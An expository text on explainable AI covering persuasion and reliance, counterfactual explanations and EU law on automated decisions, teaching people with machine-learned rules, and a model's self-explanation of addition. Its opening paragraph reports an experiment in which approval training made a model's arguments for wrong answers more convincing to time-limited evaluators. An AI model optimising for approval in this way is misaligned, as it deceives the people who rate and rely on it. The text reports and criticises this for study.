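These were small models from 2024, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors, but people who rate model outputs normally have time limits too. The experiment shows why approval is a poor target for explanations. Training removed the contradictions and obvious mistakes that had helped people reject wrong answers. The model's arguments for wrong answers became more convincing, so by the earlier calculation, a convincing argument became weaker evidence that an answer was correct.

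### The case for persuasion

Systems should sometimes try to persuade, because good advice doesn't help users who reject it. In the used-car experiment, people rejected the model's advice in 30.5% of cases, and the advice was right in about two-thirds of those. Overruling the model introduced more than twice as many errors as it corrected. People who saw only the overall advice were right 61.8% of the time, and those who also saw both partial assessments and all the explanations were right 66.9% of the time. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) adds that under-reliance can be as harmful as over-reliance but gets less attention from researchers, and cites work in which people kept rejecting correct predictions even when the predictions came with explanations.

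A second argument is that a reason can be sound without describing how the network reached its decision. The clerk who finds the earlier invoice has good reason to block the payment, even if the network flagged it because of the supplier's name. Requiring every explanation to describe the network's computation would rule out the clerk's reason and might replace it with a worse one.

The evidence supports the first argument only when the model is more reliable than the user on the cases at hand. Making users more likely to accept the model's decisions, whether or not they are correct, helps in that situation and does harm otherwise. Users can't tell from a persuasive paragraph which situation they are in.

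The second argument holds only if the user can check the reason and the check would fail if the answer were wrong. The invoice meets both conditions, because a false alarm would usually have no matching invoice to point to. "This payment fits an unusual pattern" meets neither, because the clerk can't check it and a system could attach it to any payment. The benefit from sources fits this account. But even when people can check a reason, doing so may take too much work. Wen's evaluators had the passage in front of them, and selected quotations still misled them in the three minutes they had.

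Warnings do not reliably help users judge when to accept advice. In the experiment in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities in pictures. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw highlights on the words that the model was unsure of, and some got advice that only implied the answer. Each method reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but in general none improved appropriate reliance. It seems these methods can also make people reject correct advice more often, just as explanations can make them accept wrong advice more often.

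Explaining both sides of an answer looks more promising. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, false trust was very high when people read only the case for an answer, and lowest when they also read the case against it. In a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, people followed fewer wrong recommendations when they saw highlights for both answers instead of one, but they were not more accurate overall. Two-sided explanations persuade less, so a company that measures success by acceptance has a reason to avoid them.

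When a model has a good record on similar cases, that record may be the most honest argument for accepting its advice. A buyer who knew that the advice on used cars was right three times in four could reasonably have followed it without reading any explanation. But the record supports every answer equally, so it can't help the buyer identify the wrong ones.

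## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

A good explanation could help the clerk decide what to do with the flagged invoice. Someone turned down for a loan by an automated system is in a different position, because the lender has already acted on the system's answer. The refusal stands whether or not the applicant agrees.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes that an explanation should help the person affected by a decision understand why the system reached it, find grounds for contesting it, and learn what would bring a different result next time. A loan applicant can do all of this and still think the refusal is wrong. An explanation that leads to a successful complaint has served the applicant well, though a lender that wanted the applicant to accept the refusal would consider it a failure.

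Teaching does not fit this case either. An applicant who learns how to get approved by the lender's system has learned about g, the system's answers, rather than f, which here is who will repay a loan. Analysis fits better, but few applicants would find a diagram of the system's circuits useful.

### What would have changed the result

A *counterfactual explanation* states a change in the facts that would have led to a different decision. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have offered it if the applicant had earned £45,000. They define such an explanation as a statement that the system returned a certain score because some variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Anyone who can run the system can check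 this statement by submitting the altered application, without examining how the system works inside.

In a constructed example, a lender calculates

score = income − 3 × debts + 5 × years in current job − 15 if the applicant lives in a listed postal district,

with income and debts in thousands of pounds, and lends to anyone who scores at least 20. The applicant earns £30,000, owes £10,000, has been in the same job for four years and lives in a listed district. The score is 30 − 30 + 20 − 15 = 5, which is 15 short. A neural network would have far more numbers in it, but its counterfactuals would take the same form.

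| What could have been different | Score |
|---|---|
| Income of £45,000 | 45 − 30 + 20 − 15 = 20 |
| Debts of £5,000 | 30 − 15 + 20 − 15 = 20 |
| Seven years in the job | 30 − 30 + 35 − 15 = 20 |
| An address outside the listed districts | 30 − 30 + 20 − 0 = 20 |
| Income of £36,000 and debts of £7,000 | 36 − 21 + 20 − 15 = 20 |

All five statements are true of the same refusal, and there are many more combinations. They are useful for different things. If the applicant really owes only £5,000, the second shows that the lender refused the loan because of a mistake in its records. The fourth may be grounds for a complaint, especially if most people in the listed districts belong to one ethnic group.

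The first counterfactual looks like advice to find a better-paid job, and it could be bad advice. Suppose the applicant moves to a new employer for £45,000. Their years in the current job fall to zero, and the score becomes 45 − 30 + 0 − 15 = 0, lower than before. The counterfactual was true, but it held everything else constant, and in practice changing one variable can change others. Wachter and colleagues accept that their method treats variables as if they were independent. They defend this as sensible for finding errors in the data, since one wrong entry need not affect the others, and add that accurate causal models are very hard to build. The defense works for checking a decision but much less well for planning. A counterfactual also describes only the current system, which the lender may replace before the applicant tries again.

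### Who chooses the counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues suggest looking for the smallest change that would produce the desired result. If x is the real application, x′ an altered one, g(x′) the system's score for it and y′ the score the applicant needs, a computer searches for the x′ that minimizes

λ × (g(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalizes missing the target score, and the second penalizes moving far from the real application. The program keeps increasing λ until the score is close enough to the target.

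Which change the lender reports then depends on d, the measure of distance, and somebody has to decide how many pounds of debt are equivalent to a year in a job. Wachter and colleagues propose dividing each change by how far people typically are from the median on that variable, then adding up the results. Suppose the typical distance is £10,000 for income, £10,000 for debts and five years for time in a job. The changes in the first three rows of the table then have sizes of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so the lender would tell the applicant about debts, the smallest change. If the lender instead used a group of customers whose debts typically differ from the median by £5,000, the debt change would have a size of 1.0, and the applicant would hear about time in the job, even though the application and the scoring rule were the same.

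The same thing happened when Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance test score and race. One white student had a grade average of 2.7, a test score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. With a simple squared distance, the closest inputs that gave an average prediction were an absurd grade average of 8.4 and a test score of 20.6. With the distance they recommend, the grade average could stay the same, but the test score had to rise to 34.9.

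Two of the five students in the example were Black, and the counterfactuals for both included being white. This exposed a bias in the network, and a student could use it to contest a decision (though Wachter and colleagues caution that the influence of race does not by itself prove illegal discrimination). But it is useless as advice, because students can't change their race. A law school that wanted to help students plan might therefore report only changes they can make, such as a higher test score, but this would remove the evidence of bias for students who want to complain.

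A less well-meaning organization can also choose the reasons that suit its own interests. A lender that also sells debt consolidation can mention debts, and one that fears a discrimination claim can mention income and leave out the postal district. Each statement would be true. Similarly, in the experiment by Balog and colleagues, a selection of genuine review comments shifted film viewers' choices. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals, which helps, but the lender still chooses which ones to include.

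### A phone contract in Vienna

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision is allowed on the basis of a contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person it affects to have a human intervene, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

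In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not create a binding right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in a non-binding recital, and they read Article 15 as requiring general information about a system, not the reasons for one decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took a different view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

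A mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* recounts that under an earlier ruling, known as SCHUFA, a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The agency therefore owed CK an explanation, even though the operator had refused her.

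Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. The information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. The Vienna court hearing her case saw clear signs that this information was false, since the actual assessment had been negative. Such an explanation is of little use to someone who wants to contest a refusal.

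An expert appointed by the Vienna court said CK would need, at a minimum, the data used, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU did not adopt that list. It held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result, mainly so that they can express their view and contest the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of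 the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining. The agency also had to explain how it had arrived at the real result if this differed from the one it had given CK.

The CJEU suggested that a company could comply by telling the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is very nearly a counterfactual explanation, so Wachter and colleagues correctly identified a form of explanation the Court might accept, although they were wrong about how it would read the law. In the loan example, the judgment also limits the lender's ability to steer the applicant, because the lender would have to reveal that it used their postal district. But the Court did not specify which changes a company must report, so the lender might still list the district among the data it used and give a worked example about income.

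Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies when the information includes other people's personal data. Austria generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court found this rule incompatible with the GDPR because a country cannot decide the outcome in advance. A judge may therefore still see the formula, even though it is no use to CK, and can have an expert test whether the explanation she received was true.

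### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Article 86 entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organization that used an AI system, covering the part the system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies to most of the "high-risk" uses in Annex III, including assessing people's creditworthiness (point 5(b)). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

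Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). It should therefore mainly extend that right to decisions in which a human plays a real part, such as when a loan officer considers a score along with other documents. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, which Kowalski (2026) summarizes in *AI Act*, a system can be high-risk even when a human is involved.

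It is unclear whether anyone can use this right today. The AI Act's general date of application was August 2, 2026, and the *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer Manual* (2025) from the Sozialministerium, Austria's social affairs ministry, gave that date for Article 86. A week before that date, an amendment came into force, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems, but it does not change the date for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, obligations that the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates, so on paper the right has applied since August 2026.

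But a lender would have good arguments for refusing a request. The rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed, so it is doubtful whether any system legally counts as high-risk yet. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly afterward. Read literally, this exemption covers every credit-scoring system now in use. An applicant may have to wait until December 2027 for this right, and may not get it even then if the lender keeps an old system unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. Until the courts settle the matter, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request about an automated refusal.

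The European consumer organization BEUC wants the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 86. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation is adequate only if it enables people to recognize a possible violation of their rights and complain about it. Such violations include missing human oversight, biased data and poor validation. A counterfactual reveals none of these directly, because it describes only how the output depends on the input.

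### A fourth kind of explanation?

Analysis, persuasion and teaching differ in purpose, so there is an obvious case for adding a fourth kind of explanation. Enabling someone to challenge a decision is a different purpose from getting them to accept it. Appropriate reliance does not fully capture this purpose either, because that standard concerns only whether the system's answer was right. Suppose the loan applicant would have defaulted. The refusal was then correct, and model error z is 0, but the applicant may still have a strong complaint if the postal district was an unlawful criterion. Conversely, a lender can lawfully refuse someone who would have repaid the loan in full.

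Such an explanation can be seen as a mixture of analysis and persuasion, because it has to be true of the system, as analysis requires, and give reasons a layperson can weigh, as well-founded persuasion requires. The CJEU's requirements fall into the same two groups. The account CK received seems not to have been true of the system, and a bare formula would not give a layperson reasons to weigh. Well-founded persuasion also does not have to end in agreement. Creating a new kind of explanation for every purpose would mean adding separate kinds for auditors and insurers too.

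The mixture seems the better description, because an applicant's explanation draws only on facts about the system and reasons for judging its decision. But an explanation can include both and still not help the applicant contest the decision. The lender who mentions income but omits the postal district gives a true and understandable reason, yet the applicant still doesn't know that there is something to contest. Whether explanations help people contest decisions therefore needs a separate test. Researchers could give people explanations of a set of refusals, some sound and some with a planted fault, such as a wrong debt figure or an unlawful criterion. A good method of explanation would lead people to challenge the faulty refusals, on the right grounds, much more often than the sound ones.

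## Teaching: explaining how to solve a class of problems

Someone contesting a refusal is concerned with one decision, whereas a student wants to learn something that still works on the next problem, without the network's help. A lesson should therefore be judged by a transfer test.

By this standard, a lesson can take almost any form, such as a page of rules, a set of worked examples or a series of chess moves without words. Explaining one move, or the hidden units behind it, might also help a player improve, but the only way to find out is to test the player on new problems afterward. Clancey's study of GUIDON did not include such a test.

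### Who already knows the answers

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) distinguishes *emulation* from *discovery*. In emulation, a network learns from labels that people supplied, as in recognizing objects in photographs. In discovery, the labels record what happened in the world, such as whether a defendant committed a crime while out on bail.

People rarely need a network to teach them an emulation task, because either nearly everyone can already do it or experts can teach it. For a discovery task, the network may be the best available source of a method, and there is no textbook to check the lesson against. Lai and colleagues treat emulation and discovery as ends of a continuum, because a novice can still discover something new from a network that only copies experts.

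### Is a procedure an explanation?

Keil's remark about cash machines, which Tan quotes, can be used to object to the idea of teaching as explanation. The argument would be that if people can operate the machine without understanding it, then a procedure for operating it explains nothing, and lessons in problem solving are only instructions, like recipes and repair manuals.

The objection is right about some procedures. Suppose someone has memorized "card, four digits, third button on the left, second button on the right" to withdraw cash. The sequence works on one machine but not on another with a different menu. A second person knows that the steps let the bank identify the account, check that the customer is entitled to use it, and find out how much money to pay. This person can probably use an unfamiliar machine, even though neither person knows how it counts the notes. Unlike the memorized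 recipe, the second person's method comes with reasons that make it possible to adapt it, and those reasons explain the task without explaining how the machine works.

Tan uses another example, from Wilson and Keil, to show why reasons are useful. Most drivers can predict that the car will start when they turn the key, but someone who could explain in detail why it starts could probably also predict what would happen if various parts of the engine were missing. Similarly, a doctor who knows the purpose of the tetracycline rule can tell when to break it.

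*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), a paper on automated decisions, is more lenient. It counts something as an explanation only if it works as one in practice, which requires it to be usable and useful to the recipient. That seems a sensible minimum, but a recipe can be useful too. Teaching a recipe may even produce the same scores as teaching a method if the test problems closely resemble the ones in the lesson. To distinguish the two, the test has to change something that the reasons behind the method cover and the recipe does not, such as the menu on the cash machine.

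### Michie's three criteria

The AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988 that machine learning should sometimes have to pass a test of teaching. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) sets out his three criteria. A *weak* learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A *strong* learner must also state what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as a written rule. An *ultra-strong* learner must also teach what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who has only studied the training data.

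Most neural networks meet only the weak criterion. The ultra-strong one, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) puts it, "turns explanation into an empirical question." It also includes a comparison that experimenters often leave out. People who see examples and find out the right answers will usually improve a little without any lesson, so the effect of the lesson is

(gain of the group that had the lesson) − (gain of the group that only practiced),

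where both gains come from tests that people take without the network. The following numbers are invented.

| Percentage correct | Before | With the network | Afterward, alone | Gain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson | 50 | – | 68 | 18 |
| Practice only | 50 | – | 60 | 10 |
| Network's answers on screen | 50 | 80 | 52 | 2 |

The lesson group gained 18 points and the practice group gained 10, so the effect of the lesson was 8 points. A researcher with no practice group would have reported 18. The people who could see the network's answers scored highest, at 80%, but they kept only 2 of the 30 points they had gained once the network was gone, so they learned almost nothing from the assistance. Compared with the practice group, the effect is −8, because they would have learned more by practicing without help.

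### Rules that are hard to find and easy to use

Muggleton and colleagues wanted to show that a machine could meet the ultra-strong criterion. They used Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples, and measured comprehension in much the same way as a school reading test, by having people study a rule briefly and then answer questions about it. One of their sample questions goes roughly like this:

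*X is p of Y if X is p1 of some Z, and that Z is p1 of Y. X is p1 of Y if X is the father or the mother of Y. John is Mary's father, and Mary is Harry's mother. Is John p of Harry?*

The answer is yes, because p1 means "parent" and p means "grandparent". The rule would have been much easier to read with those words in it. Muggleton and colleagues found that comprehension depended on a rule's complexity and on whether it contained nameless terms of this kind.

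In the main experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, participants could not learn a relation from a set of examples, but they could apply the definition that Metagol had learned. The researchers conclude that some relations are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once stated. Teaching by machine can help most with these relations.

A learned rule can also do harm, as Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) report in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*. They call a machine's explanations harmful if people who learned with them score lower than people who learned alone. If the two groups start out equally good, the difference in scores equals the difference in gains.

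They first tried noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and found no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played it well. So they disguised it as the Island Game, in which players claim territories and win by holding three on one island or three with the same resource. The nine territories correspond to the squares of noughts and crosses, and the winning combinations to its winning lines.

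A program called MIPlain learned rules for winning noughts and crosses in one, two or three moves. Its rule for winning in two is to make a move that leaves you with exactly two pairs and your opponent with none. A pair is two of one player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. Suppose X has the top left and bottom right corners, and O has the center and the top right. X should take the bottom left. This blocks O's diagonal and gives X pairs down the left side and along the bottom, and O can block only one of them.

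An earlier program, MIGO, had learned a rule that picks winning moves without using pairs. The rule amounts to choosing a move after which the opponent can't win at once and has no reply that prevents your win on the next turn. In this example, someone following the rule would have to look for a winning answer to each of O's four replies. Counting pairs gives the same move with much less work.

Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people online and analyzed the results of the 58 whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low, 29 in each of two groups. Everyone learned what a pair was, answered 15 questions, trained on nine positions and then answered 15 more questions. Both groups saw the right answers during training, and one group also saw explanations based on MIPlain's rules. The group that saw only the answers controls for practice, so the design isolates the effect of the explanations.

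The explanations made no difference to winning in one move. People who had seen them did better than the practice group at winning in two (p = 0.028), but their performance at winning in three got worse (p = 0.005). The rule for winning in three is correct. The player makes a single pair, waits for the opponent to block it, and then makes two pairs at once. Ai and colleagues think that people learned only part of this rule, and that this was worse than relying on their own judgment.

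They explain the pattern by a "cognitive window" with two limits. To be useful, a rule has to require less mental work than solving the problem directly. "Make a move that wins" fails this condition, since it is what anybody would do anyway. A rule also has to be short enough to learn. Ai and colleagues assume that learners search among possible rules, and estimate the number of candidates as

mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n),

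where n is the number of clauses in the rule, m is the number of sentence patterns a clause can follow, p is the number of basic terms, and j is the number of conditions allowed in a clause. With m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, there are 1,024 candidates for a rule of two clauses, about a million for four, and about 34 billion for seven. The rule for winning in three has seven.

The limits are less certain than the formula makes them appear. Ai and colleagues put them at two clauses for the online group and four for a small group of university students, based on how much of the strategy people could describe in writing. These descriptions came from the same experiment whose results the limits are supposed to explain. The student comparison was far too small to confirm anything, with two people in one group and seven in the other. The final questions were rotated or flipped versions of the initial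 ones, so the test covered very few distinct positions.

A later paper with almost the same title, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (September 2025), reports that explanations written by language models were not yet enough to teach people an active learning strategy, a way of choosing which example to ask about next. The researchers judged understanding by how well people made predictions, because people's own reports of what they understood can be biased. Newer models may well do better, but clearer wording alone wouldn't reduce the number of steps a learner has to remember and carry out to apply a difficult rule.

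### Why "Chicago" gives a fake review away

Lai and colleagues tried to teach people a discovery task, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half were genuine, and half were written by people paid to imagine a stay. People are poor at telling such reviews apart, but a simple word-counting model got 86.3% right, and BERT, a larger neural language model, got 90.9%.

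The word "Chicago" was one of the strongest signs of a fake, probably because someone making up a visit has no particular places to write about and mentions the city instead. A model needs only the word, but a person who sees "Chicago" highlighted in red can't tell what is wrong with it.

The researchers made several kinds of tutorial from the simple model. One gave guidelines, for example that fake reviews contain more emotional words and more superlatives, and that genuine ones say more about concrete things such as the bathroom. In others, the learner classified ten reviews and saw, for each, the right answer and the ten words that mattered most to the model. These reviews were chosen either at random or by a program, which in one version made important words recur at intervals, as language courses do. The last kind combined guidelines and examples.

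In the main experiment, 480 people each judged 20 new reviews without help. Each of the five tutorials had been taken by 80 of them, and the other 80 had no tutorial. All five tutorial groups did better than the group without one, but they got only about 60% of the reviews right, compared with 50% for guessing. The improvement was statistically significant for the guidelines and for the random examples. There was no detectable difference between carefully chosen examples and random ones.

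The group without a tutorial also had no practice, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the model's explanations from the effect of seeing ten reviews with their right answers. People who only read the list of guidelines did about as well as those who worked through examples, which is some evidence that the benefit didn't come only from practice.

People's opinions of the tutorials again did not reliably indicate how much the tutorials helped. About 90% of those who had both guidelines and examples found them useful, the highest share of any group, but their improvement was not quite statistically significant.

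Lai and colleagues had also watched 16 students work through the tutorials while thinking aloud. Of the 12 who saw examples, seven memorized words or matched patterns, and all 12 were confused about why the model had highlighted the words it did. One of them said, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." That student had learned a recipe that works on new reviews of the same hotels, and so would pass a transfer test that used them. But Lai and colleagues point out that in a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" is probably part of a specific comparison with another city. Someone who knows that people who invent hotel stays have few details to give could allow for this, and might start to suspect reviews that keep mentioning New York.

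*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* suggests that if an automated scientist could teach human scientists a new principle, that would be important evidence that it had found more than an uninterpretable correlation. The hotel reviews are a reason for caution, because people can also learn a correlation, and it will improve their scores as long as the test comes from the same source as the lesson.

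When people could also see the highlighted words during the test, with colors showing which answer each word supported, their accuracy rose to about 70%. This gain came from assistance during the test, and the models alone were still far more accurate. In a further experiment, all 480 participants had highlights during the test. Those with highlights from the simple model did better than those with highlights from BERT, with or without a tutorial, even though BERT was the more accurate model.

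### Keeping the answer back

Many systems show a recommendation and an explanation together, hoping that users will learn from them. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether they do, using questions such as which of two meals contains more fat. Each question depended on a single nutrition fact, for example that avocados are high in fat. Participants answered questions about each of eight facts three times, in shuffled order. The first time was a pre-test, the second came with some form of help, and the third was a test without help. For comparison, some facts came with no help the second time, and participants learned only whether their answer was right.

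The first experiment, with 251 people, tested giving participants a recommendation plus an explanation. People made better decisions while they had this help, but they learned no more than from practice alone. In the second, with 268 people, participants had to give their own answer before they saw the recommendation and explanation. Gajos and Mamykina had expected this to make them think harder, but the results were the same. In the third, with 221 people, participants saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer. They made better decisions and also learned, and a repeat with 300 people gave the same result.

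Gajos and Mamykina compare this with navigation aids. In one study they cite, people using a map that showed their position found their way equally well with or without turn arrows, but they learned more about their surroundings without the arrows. Gajos and Mamykina hypothesize that people process an explanation properly only if they need it to reach a decision. *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty, 2023) cites related research in which people learned more by producing explanations than by receiving them.

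The hypothesis is plausible, but the experiments measured learning, not effort, and compared each kind of help with practice rather than with the other kinds. The AI was also simulated and always right, so nobody lost points by copying its answers. And people learned something closer to a list of facts than a method. Someone who remembers that avocados are fatty can answer another question about avocados, but not one about olives. In chess, people have learned from recommended moves that came with carefully written explanations, though Gajos and Mamykina suspect that chess players think hard about a move even when they've been given the answer.

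### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

The most ambitious attempt to teach people something only a network had learned also comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title.

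They began with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed, since these were likely to involve things it had learned only toward the end of its training. In each position, AlphaZero considers many possible continuations. The researchers took the one it preferred and some that it had judged worse, and recorded the activations in one layer after each move. They then looked for a list of numbers v, as many of them zero as possible, such that

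v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step,

where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred continuation and z⁻ for those along a worse one. (The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.) If there were only two hidden units, with activations 3 and 1 in the good continuation and 1 and 2 in the bad one, then v = (1, 0) would qualify, because 3 is more than 1, and v = (0, 1) would not. Each such v is a candidate "concept", something that AlphaZero's preferred play has more of. Other positions that satisfy the same condition serve as examples of the concept.

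Schut and colleagues filtered out the candidate concepts that were not useful for teaching, which removed 97.6% of them. For this, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a pupil, one that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of a concept's examples. They trained the pupil on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less.

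The next filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each v from activation patterns in AlphaZero's own games, and then from those in games between human grandmasters. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters. Because the novelty filter detects what is missing from human games, it may keep ideas that players know but don't use because they distrust them.

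Each grandmaster then solved puzzles from three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and solved new ones from the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

| Puzzles solved | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grandmaster 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Grandmaster 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grandmaster 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
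| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, where a black pawn attacks it by moving to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The only difference is that the pawn is now on h6, but this exposes Black's king, and White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count is nine points for six. The sacrifice would lose without the pawn on h6. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterward.

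Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small because such mixed results imply at least 0.3. The gain is still clearly above zero.

It's less clear what caused the gain. No grandmaster practiced without AlphaZero's solutions or studied its solutions to unrelated puzzles, so there was no control group to compare the gain against. The network pupil had a control of the second kind, and the human pupils needed one just as much. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. They reasonably think this is less likely with players who look for hidden ideas all the time, but a player who has just seen a dozen surprising solutions could well be more willing to trust a surprising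 move. Also, a puzzle counted as solved when the player chose AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so its move is probably the best one or close to it, but strictly the test measured agreement with the model function g, not with the task function f.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems fair. It's encouraging that even players this strong improved after seeing so few examples. On a strict reading, the study also falls short of Michie's ultra-strong criterion, which requires the machine to state its knowledge in symbols, because the grandmasters saw only moves. The researchers describe the concepts only tentatively. If the grandmasters did learn a method, they worked out the reasons for the moves themselves, which a beginner shown the same moves could hardly have done.

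### What a teacher may simplify

A lesson doesn't have to be faithful to the network. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty even say that explaining the system's algorithm may not be necessary for learning. For example, the ordinary way to add modulo 113 makes a good lesson, although the network works with angles.

The teacher may even give up some accuracy. Suppose a network's full method gives the right answer to 95% of yes-or-no questions, but people who study it carry it out correctly only 60% of the time. A simpler rule is right 85% of the time, and people carry it out correctly 95% of the time. When people slip, they give the opposite answer, which is occasionally the right one. If slips are equally likely on all questions, people's accuracy is

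full method: 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 59%

simple rule: 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05 ≈ 82%.

In the Island Game, people did worse after studying a correct rule that was too long for them. Similarly, with the hotel reviews, people benefited more from the less accurate model's highlights.

A faithful explanation can also do harm, because a pupil who learns a network's rule perfectly will copy its mistakes, such as the simplified chess network's wrong threshold for a sound sacrifice. This is one reason people can learn only a limited amount about the task from explanations of a model. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty warn that explanations can hinder learning when they expose people to misleading regularities, and that a simplified account may make people feel they understand without learning.

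But in a discovery task, the reason to trust the lesson is the network's track record, which supports only the network's own method. If the teacher replaces that method with an easier one, the new method needs its own test. Such a test is often simple to run, because a computer can apply the new rule to thousands of cases with known outcomes before anyone teaches it to a person.

Leaving out the reasons or the limits is riskier than leaving out the mechanism. For example, a tutorial on fake reviews can omit how the model weighs words. But if it omits that all the reviewed hotels were in Chicago, a learner judging reviews of New York hotels won't know that the best clue may indicate the opposite there.

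## When a language model explains its own answer

Researchers use the term *self-explanation* for text in which a language model states how or why it reached its answer. When a model explains how it added two numbers, readers can take the explanation as a lesson in addition, as a reason to accept the answer, or as an account of what happened inside the model. Such a lesson can leave out how any particular network adds.

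In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in 2024, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the method most people learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

### Two paths to 95

To find out what the model had really done, the researchers used a substitute model built from 30 million features, which approximately reproduce the original's activations and often have a recognizable meaning. They traced which features affected which others and drew a graph of the steps from question to answer. The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by changing the activity of features in that model.

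Researchers labeled the features involved in addition by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recording when each feature was active. The graph for 36 + 59 shows two parallel paths.

1. On the rough path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
2. On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate one that works like an entry in a memorized addition table. It leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.
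3. The two results combine. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The estimate can be rough. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than five away from 95 is enough to identify it. The model doesn't need to carry a digit, because the estimate already takes both full numbers into account.

When the researchers drew the graph for the conversation in which the model explained itself, they found that the same features had produced the 95. They also tested the addition-table feature in a different setting, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of that volume is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

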